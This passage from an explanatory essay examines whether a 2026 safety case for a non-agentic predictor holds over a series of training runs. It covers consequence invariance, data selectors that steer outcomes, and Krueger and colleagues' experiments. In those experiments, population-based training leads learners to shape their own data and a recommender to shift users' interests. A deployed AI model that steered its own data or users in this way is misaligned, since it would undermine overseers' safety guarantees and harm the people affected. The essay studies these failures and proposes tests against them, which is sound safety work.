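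Because of the coverage problem, the model may undervalue a better policy, and then a deeper search inside the model won't find it. When He and colleagues removed the learned policy's guidance from the search, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with a perfect model. MuZero's normal search avoids some of these errors because the learned policy steers it towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

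### Serving a new goal

A planner can use an existing model for a new goal only if the model predicts the quantities that define the goal and is accurate in the situations the new plan would lead to. Likelihood training meets the first condition if the training records include those quantities. Neither likelihood training nor reward training guarantees accuracy in those situations.

A value-equivalent model can also serve some new goals. Grimm and colleagues prove that, when rewards are known, a model that is value equivalent for a set of functions is also value equivalent for every weighted sum of them. A model trained to get the values of both yield and residue right could therefore serve managers who weigh the two differently. Each added goal reduces how much the model can leave out.

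One model can be trained for many goals at once. Rawat describes TD-MPC2, a system that learns rewards and values without reconstructing observations. One version learned 80 control tasks together, and its average score rose from 16.0 to 70.6 as it grew from 1 million to 317 million weights. However, performance on trained tasks is weak evidence of performance on new ones.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, then tested it on new tasks with different reward functions. Its success rate was 97.6% on the training tasks and 26.5% on the new ones. After training on 45 tasks, the rates were 77.2% and 17.7%. They then added a loss for reconstructing the camera image, which pushes the model to keep information that the reward doesn't require. The success rates on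 new tasks barely changed, at 25.0% with ten training tasks and 18.5% with 45.

This result is limited evidence against observation-predicting models. Nobody told the agent the new reward function, so the experiment didn't test replanning for a known goal. The version with image reconstruction also kept MuZero's three losses and learned from data collected for the old tasks. Anand and colleagues suspect that the biased data and the task-specific gradients both limited transfer, and that discovering the new reward may have been the main obstacle.

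Predicting observations helped when the goal stayed the same and the surroundings changed. On unseen levels of 16 video games, image reconstruction raised MuZero's average score from 0.50 to 0.57, out of a maximum of 1. In one game, plain MuZero's hidden state contained the character's exact position only for the current moment, while the version with reconstruction also predicted it several steps ahead.

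The amount of new data needed for a new goal depends on both the loss and the old selector. In the company with two plants, the likelihood-trained predictor is already accurate about how often cool runs leave residue, because the old goal favoured running cool. Given the new penalty, the planner can change its plan for plant 1 without retraining the predictor, provided the predictor is also accurate about hot runs and regeneration. The value-equivalent model needs retraining, but if the residue was recorded, the company can retrain it on the old records without new experiments.

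If the company recorded only yields, it can't use either model for the new goal without running new trials. Trials on five cool days in each plant would probably be enough, since more than 99% of the time the more common result would correctly show whether residue is usual or rare.

A new goal can require more experiments if the existing data has gaps. If the old selector ran 90 trials of catalyst B and only 10 of catalyst A, and the new goal requires knowing A's success rate about as precisely as B's, then roughly 80 more trials of A are needed, whether the model was trained on likelihood or on reward.

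## Whether a safety guarantee for one training run covers a series of runs

A selector's past choices of data matter for safety as well as for serving a new goal. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 safety case that a single training run is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But a laboratory that keeps experimenting goes through many runs, and someone with a goal chooses the new data before each one.

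### What the safety case covers

The predictor in the safety case estimates how likely y is, given x. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior for a broad prior and a fixed set of records. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code, calls the predictor and determines what to release. The scaffold includes a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. For example, if an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

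The records come in two forms. A factual record reports a measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Most other text becomes a record that a named source made a claim at a certain time. For example, the record that the Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards is true, but the predictor has to estimate separately how likely the claim is. Bengio and colleagues intend this marking to keep the predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose text it learns from. In a laboratory notebook, it would separate "the chemist wrote that B is the better catalyst" from the measured results with B.

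The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose released answers raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit despite the guardrail. It assumes that among randomly initialised predictors with any given loss, at most a fraction R are dangerous, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most C. The chance is then at most C × R. With R = 10⁻¹² and C = 1,000, it is at most one in a billion. These values are illustrative, since nobody can compute R or C directly.

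The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose guardrail must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Real errors would not be independent, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The argument for a small C is that training doesn't favor those particular errors, which depends on consequence invariance.

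### Consequence invariance

Fornasiere and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Consequence invariance is meant to keep training from introducing such a preference. The safety case states consequence invariance both as a rule for engineers and as a mathematical symmetry.

Requirement 3.36 covers the loss, the update rule and the choice among checkpoints (saved versions of the predictor). None of them may reward or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of using its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects.

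The symmetry uses shuffles. A shuffle σ is a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past as it is and preserves the prior probability of every event. The past includes the records, the choices of what to record and anything that could have caused the records. The future includes the answers that the scaffold releases and everything that follows from them. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and every question it can answer in both forms,

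Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

For example, suppose a company will toss a fair coin to decide which of two identical plants gets a new reactor. Swapping heads and tails, along with everything that follows from them, is a shuffle. An invariant predictor must therefore give each plant the same chance of getting the reactor. It must also forecast the same profit for the north plant if it gets the reactor as for the south plant if it does.

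Requirement 5.4 applies this symmetry to training. A predictor and its shuffled version must have the same loss, and an update from one predictor to another must be as likely as the update between their shuffled versions.

The exact posterior is consequence-invariant, and the proof is short. Write D for the dataset and P₀ for the prior. The posterior's answer to the shuffled question is

P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

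The shuffle leaves D unchanged because D belongs to the past, so σD can replace D in both the numerator and the denominator. Both are then prior probabilities of shuffled events, which equal those of the original events. The ratio is therefore P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D), which is the posterior probability of y given x without the shuffle.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of what the symmetry excludes, in which a number moves up or down by 1 at each step. The released forecast affects the direction, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for an upward step becomes the true probability. A predictor could steer the number towards 3 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number is below 3 and 1/4 whenever it is above. But exchanging up and down is a shuffle, so an invariant predictor's forecasts at 1 and at −1 must add up to 1. Invariance therefore excludes steering towards 3, which requires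 a forecast of 3/4 at both. It allows steering towards 0, which requires 1/4 at 1 and 3/4 at −1.

The protection therefore depends on which symmetries exist. If the past already determines a future event, no shuffle moves it, so the definition places no limit on the forecast. Bengio and colleagues also warn that Requirement 5.4 is hard to check from a predictor's answers alone, and they leave its exact relation to Requirement 3.36 for future work.

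### The terms on data

Each run trains on a fixed dataset. Observations of the effects of released answers may enter only a later run's dataset, as ordinary records with their sources marked.

The formal model has variables for what someone chose to observe, so the posterior is conditional on both the choice and the result. The model treats the choice variables as causally exogenous, meaning none of its equations determines them. The formal model also excludes any causal model in which a run's own released answers helped cause the records that the run trains on.

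The causes of a run's training data may include answers from an earlier run. If a predictor trained on 20 trials leads a chemist to test catalyst B ten more times, and a later run trains on all 30, the old forecast was made before that run began and influenced its data.

The safety case also assumes that data collection is neutral, meaning that the prior and the dataset serve only as evidence and nobody has engineered them so that the resulting posterior steers people towards harm. Bengio and colleagues think it would be difficult to choose data that has this effect, especially when sources are marked, and that the effect is very unlikely to arise by accident. Their analysis excludes deliberate attacks of this kind.

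The system that Fornasiere and colleagues describe does not run experiments or seek new knowledge, so someone else has to choose the experiments. Users also cannot give it a drive to resolve uncertainty.

### From one run to the next

The proof of invariance works for any dataset with a nonzero prior probability, regardless of how the records were chosen. Ten years of trials give an invariant posterior whether they were chosen for profit or at random. Several consequences for a series of runs follow from the definitions, although Bengio and colleagues do not draw them.

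The set of shuffles shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the north and south plants have untested reactors of the same design. In the first run, exchanging the two plants' future results is a shuffle, so the predictor has to treat the plants alike. A selector who owns shares in the north plant then runs 90 trials there and 10 in the south plant. In the next run, those results are in the past, so exchanging them is no longer a shuffle. The new predictor may be far better at predicting the north plant's results and still be invariant. If the selector had owned shares in the south plant instead, the new predictor would have been different but also invariant.

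That difference affects only where the predictor is well informed, but a selector who watches the forecasts can have a larger effect. Suppose a chemical process leaks in 10% of trials, and a safety board will approve it if the forecast chance of a leak falls below 5%. The predictor's prior treats every leak rate as equally likely, so after n trials with k leaks, its forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The operators retrain the predictor after every trial, and the manager may order up to 99 trials.

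If the manager commits to all 99 trials, the forecast ends below 5% with a probability of about 2.5%. A manager who wants approval can instead stop as soon as the forecast is low enough. Nineteen trials without a leak are enough, because the forecast is then 1/21, or 4.8%. So are 39 trials with one leak or 59 with two. Stopping early raises the probability of approval to about 19%. A manager who wants the process rejected can order no trials and leave the forecast at 50%.

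Each predictor in this example is the exact posterior for its dataset, and the record includes every outcome. Adding the manager's identity and motive to the data would not change the posterior, because the decision to stop depends only on recorded results and so cancels from the likelihood, as explained earlier. But the series ends in approval about eight times as often when the manager wants approval as when the manager follows a fixed plan. Choosing data to produce a particular effect can therefore be easy if the selector sees each new forecast and someone acts when the forecast crosses a cutoff.

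Bayes' rule does limit what a selector can achieve. Take catalyst A, with three successes in ten trials. With the same flat prior, the forecast is 4/12. Another trial would move it to 5/13 after a success or 4/13 after a failure. Weighted by the predictor's own probabilities for the two results, the average is

4/12 × 5/13 + 8/12 × 4/13 = 4/12

If the predictor is the exact posterior and the manager has no relevant information that the record lacks, the manager's choice of experiments can't change the average forecast across the leak rates that the prior allows. The manager gains approvals for a process with a 10% leak rate by exploiting the variation of individual forecasts around that average.

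The theorem's probability bound extends to a series of runs more easily than its limit on harm does. If each of 20 runs has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous predictor, the chance that any of them does is at most 20 in a billion. But a predictor counts as safe if it raises the log-odds of harm by no more than a set limit. If that limit is 0.1 and 20 successive predictors each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.1, the total increase is 2, which raises a 1% chance of harm to about 7%. Bengio and colleagues note that many acceptable answers from one predictor could add up similarly. They leave interacting predictors to future work.

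Each run also measures danger by its own posterior. If a run's data make a process look safer than it is, the posterior understates the risk, and a predictor that gives the same low estimate counts as safe. The theorem doesn't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Missing data are less worrying here than misleading data, because a broad prior leaves the risk uncertain and the guardrail should then be cautious.

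### What the authors can reply

Bengio and colleagues can best reply that their argument concerns hidden goals in the predictor, and that a selector's goal does not create one there. Each run trains on data that already exist, so no run rewards the predictor for influencing the selector, for example with a forecast that tempts the chemist to run a certain experiment. In the leak example, the predictor would give the same forecast whether the manager hoped for approval or rejection.

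The design also puts any needed agency where people can inspect it. Under Requirement 5.19, every selection step in the scaffold must follow explicit, audited criteria, including the choice of experiments if the scaffold makes it. A learned component that chooses searches or other tool calls should count a call as successful only if it improves the predictor's fit, not because of the call's effects on the world.

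The paper also does not claim that everything people build on the predictor is safe. It accepts that a scaffold and a disinterested predictor may together form an agent. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which is LawZero's announcement of the safety case, likewise excludes larger agentic systems from the guarantee and describes agentic extensions as a current direction of LawZero's research.

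The reply is convincing about the predictor. It also means that the safety of a series depends on the audit of the selector, and a selector's code may not reveal much about its effects. "Test the catalyst with the highest forecast" is a short rule with no hidden purpose, but it can permanently exclude a good catalyst after a few unlucky trials. An auditor would have to examine the rule's effects over many rounds. If an outside customer chooses the experiments, the selector isn't part of the scaffold, and Requirement 5.19 doesn't apply to it.

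The scaffold also has to choose when several forecasts would each come true if released. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a startup whose investors read the forecast of its success. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number correct. Any rule for picking one gives the system some discretion over the founder's future and would also affect the data the next run receives. Heitzig proposes using a fixed mathematical rule to determine a set of probabilities to report. In the startup example, one version of the rule gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. This removes the choice among forecasts, but a selector that receives the range still has to decide which experiment to run.

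### Choosing data and choosing predictors

An operator who trains several predictors and keeps the most profitable one is selecting directly for the goal. Requirement 3.36 forbids this, but the only constraint on a selector's choice of experiments is the assumption that data collection is neutral.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effects of choosing among predictors on tiny problems in which a learner can accept worse results now to change its own data and get better results later. They say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve performance, and that the training method reveals it when a learner with enough capacity and experience would tend to learn that behaviour.

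In one test for prediction, the learner forecasts two random numbers, each with mean zero and variance 1, so the best forecast for each is zero. These forecasts have a total squared error of 2 on average. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Repeatedly forecasting zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second lowers the average error to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by not learning to do this, because each step uses only the current error, which pulls the second forecast back towards zero.

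Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights. The ranking used the loss on the last step of each interval, so learners that had made their own data easier to predict could rank higher. Each learner still minimised the same loss as before, but with large populations this method often failed the test.

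In their test for reinforcement learning, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The agents were supposed to care only about the current reward, so they should have defected. Agents trained with a basic learning algorithm did. Population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals, because agents that always cooperate rank above agents that always defect.

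The effect sometimes appeared without any choice among learners. Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the reward that followed each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. If both previous moves were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and mostly defects after defecting, when they are lower. In the failed runs, both averages stayed near −0.07, and the behaviour persisted when the team extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

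These failures depended on a special start, in which the agent had one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and its previous move counted as cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The failures still show that an agent with no stake in the future can act as if it had one because its own choices skew its data. The unobserved previous move plays the same role as the unrecorded cloudiness of the catalyst batches. If the agent recorded its previous move, each row of the table would show that defecting earns more.

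Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of changing one copy goes to the next learner there. With swapping, no Q-learning run in the prisoner's dilemma became mostly cooperative. Swapping also brought population-based training close to the baseline, except that with ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

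The remedy, context swapping, did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommending an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations used the service more. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. When compared at the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. Context swapping slowed learning without population-based training, and had little effect on the amount of change with it. The copies of the environment became less alike, so behaviour that suited one copy might not suit another.

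Later work has treated this as a design problem. Heitzig cites the study when describing a preference for easily predicted worlds as a plausible hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues' rules exclude the mechanism because they forbid choosing among checkpoints based on errors measured after deployment. Even a company that kept whichever predictor was most accurate in use last quarter would break this rule.

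Such selection is much stronger when each round inherits the weights of the previous winner. If an operator trains 20 predictors from separate random starts and keeps the most profitable one, the chance of keeping a dangerous one is at most 20 times the chance for a single run. If each later round starts from copies of the last winner, the factor could grow to as much as 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, after ten rounds. That would be enough to offset odds of one in 10¹². The estimator that Fornasiere and colleagues describe starts from random weights, and if every run in a series does so, only the data carry over between runs.

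Choosing data can also become a way of choosing predictors. Suppose a company prepares 20 batches of data, trains a predictor on each, deploys all 20 predictors and keeps the batch that produced the most profitable one. Every run has a fixed dataset and an invariant loss, but the company has still selected a predictor by its consequences. Requirement 3.36 excludes this only if choosing the batch counts as part of the training process. The introduction to the safety case states a broader rule, that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors. To follow it, a company would have to choose each batch before seeing how predictors trained on the alternatives perform.

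### Tests for the influence of a goal

A goal-swap test compares predictors trained on records from selectors with different goals, as proposed earlier, but over a whole series of runs. For example, one selector maximises yield and the other looks for failures. Each selector is teamed with a copy of the same untrained predictor, and both teams start with the same records and the same budget for experiments. After several rounds, both predictors answer the same randomly drawn questions. Operators should repeat each series several times, because even two teams with the same goal will get different results by chance.

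Comparing the two predictors' answers isn't enough. Suppose the yield selector gives 10 trials to catalyst A and 90 to B, and the failure selector does the reverse. The typical gap between their forecasts, averaged over the two catalysts, is 0.16, about the same as the gap between two teams with the same goal. For independent series, the mean squared gap between teams with different goals exceeds the average for teams with the same goal by the squared difference between the two goals' average forecasts. That difference is zero here because both selectors' forecasts are right on average.

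The selectors' influence appears only when someone compares the predictors' answers with the true rates for each catalyst separately. Each predictor has a smaller typical error for the catalyst its selector tested more. The neutral questions therefore need answers from new experiments.

A systematic difference is easier to find. In the temperature example, the straight-line predictor trained on nine cold trials for every hot one forecasts a yield of about 1.0 at temperature 0, while the one trained on the reverse proportions forecasts about 3.3. The gap would remain if each were trained on more trials in the same proportions.

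The goal-swap test can miss an influence that both goals share. If both selectors avoid an expensive experiment, both predictors will lack data on it, and their answers may agree but be wrong. A third series with randomly chosen experiments would help reveal this. A one-round test would also miss effects that build up over several rounds, such as the gradual loss of options when a predictor proposes experiments.

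Some influences appear only in the results of whole series. In the leak example, every forecast would pass a check against the exact posterior. But about ten of 50 series would end in approval under the manager who wants it, compared with about one of 50 under the fixed plan. Comparing these results requires repeating the entire process, which is feasible in simulation but expensive in a laboratory.

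Operators could use the definition of invariance to build a mirror test. They would set up two situations that the predictor has no reason to distinguish, such as the coin toss between identical plants, and check that it gives matching answers to matching questions. A mismatch would show that the predictor is not invariant, but passing the test would provide little information about the selector, because the test leaves out everything that the data already distinguish. Bengio and colleagues present the definition as a specification rather than a practical test, since finding a violation requires first finding a suitable symmetry.

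They propose a different experiment for their theorem, which is to train many predictors from independent random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The experiment also can't detect the selector's effect if all the runs use the same dataset. Repeating it on datasets collected by selectors with different goals would make that effect detectable.

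Context swapping suggests another comparison, between two kinds of series. In one, each predictor would train on experiments chosen using its own forecasts. In the other, it would train on experiments chosen using another predictor's forecasts under the same selection rule. A difference in results would point to feedback from a predictor's own quirks. The comparison would not detect the effect of the selectors' shared goal, because that goal affects both kinds of series equally.
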